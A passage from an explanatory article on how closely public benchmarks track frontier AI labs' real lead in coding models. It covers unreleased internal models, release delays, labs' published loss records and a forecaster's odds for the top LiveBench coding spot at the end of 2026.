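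The public margin can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that labs A and B both improve by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, and that each lab's best internal model is some number of months ahead of its best public one. Then:

A's private margin = A's public margin + 14/12 × (A's months ahead − B's months ahead)

If labs A and B have equally good public models, but A's internal models are five months ahead of its public ones and B's are two months ahead, A really leads by 3.5 points. If A leads by 3.5 points in public but has released everything it has, while B is holding back three months of progress, their best models are level. When a company took the lead on Epoch's index, its initial margin was usually smaller than 3.5 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same three-month difference would amount to seven points.

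The delay before release varies. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, at least ten weeks before ordinary customers could buy a model of that class. OpenAI was running Astra-class training experiments by late July, about six weeks before launch, but it spent some of that time finishing and securing the model. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, 117 days after announcing it. These figures don't show how long the labs are holding back their best models now.

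If labs start to keep their strongest models for internal use, public tests will become less informative. Each lab might release the most capable model it considers safe, and the public models could perform similarly because the labs' safety limits were similar. Rivals would also lose access to the leader's best tools, which now helps them catch up. A lead could then grow for some time before any outside test detected it.

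Labs have begun to publish some of the missing information. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model can compress text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's record the month before. Loss is useful for tracking progress inside a lab, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs also publish how much of their research is led by AI and how they divide their computing power. If OpenAI and Google used the same definitions, those numbers would show better than any public coding score whether one lab is extending its lead.

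### What a forecaster expected in June

In mid-2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated which company would top the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, at the end of the year. FutureSearch's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* gave these odds:

| Company | Chance of first place |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% |
| OpenAI | 39% |
| xAI | 6% |
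| Google | 5% |
| Z.ai | 2% |
| Other Chinese and open-model labs | about 3% |

FutureSearch made the forecast soon after Fable 5 launched, while the government's order kept the model off sale. Anthropic then had its largest lead of the year on several coding tests, but FutureSearch gave it less than an even chance of being first six months later. One reason applied only to LiveBench, where OpenAI held the top two places with GPT-5.2 Codex at 83.6 and GPT-5.5 at 82.5, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.1. GPT-5.2 Codex ranked above the newer GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not have been a good measure of how well these models worked as coding agents.

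The question won't have an answer until December 31. On other coding tests in late November and early December, first place depended on the task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking of coding agents, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Arena's vote on web pages. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had come first in Artificial Analysis' run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Google had also placed ahead of OpenAI there. Nearly equal odds for Anthropic and OpenAI still look sensible. The 5% for Google and the 5% or so for all the Chinese and open-model labs together look low, at least as odds for coding in general.
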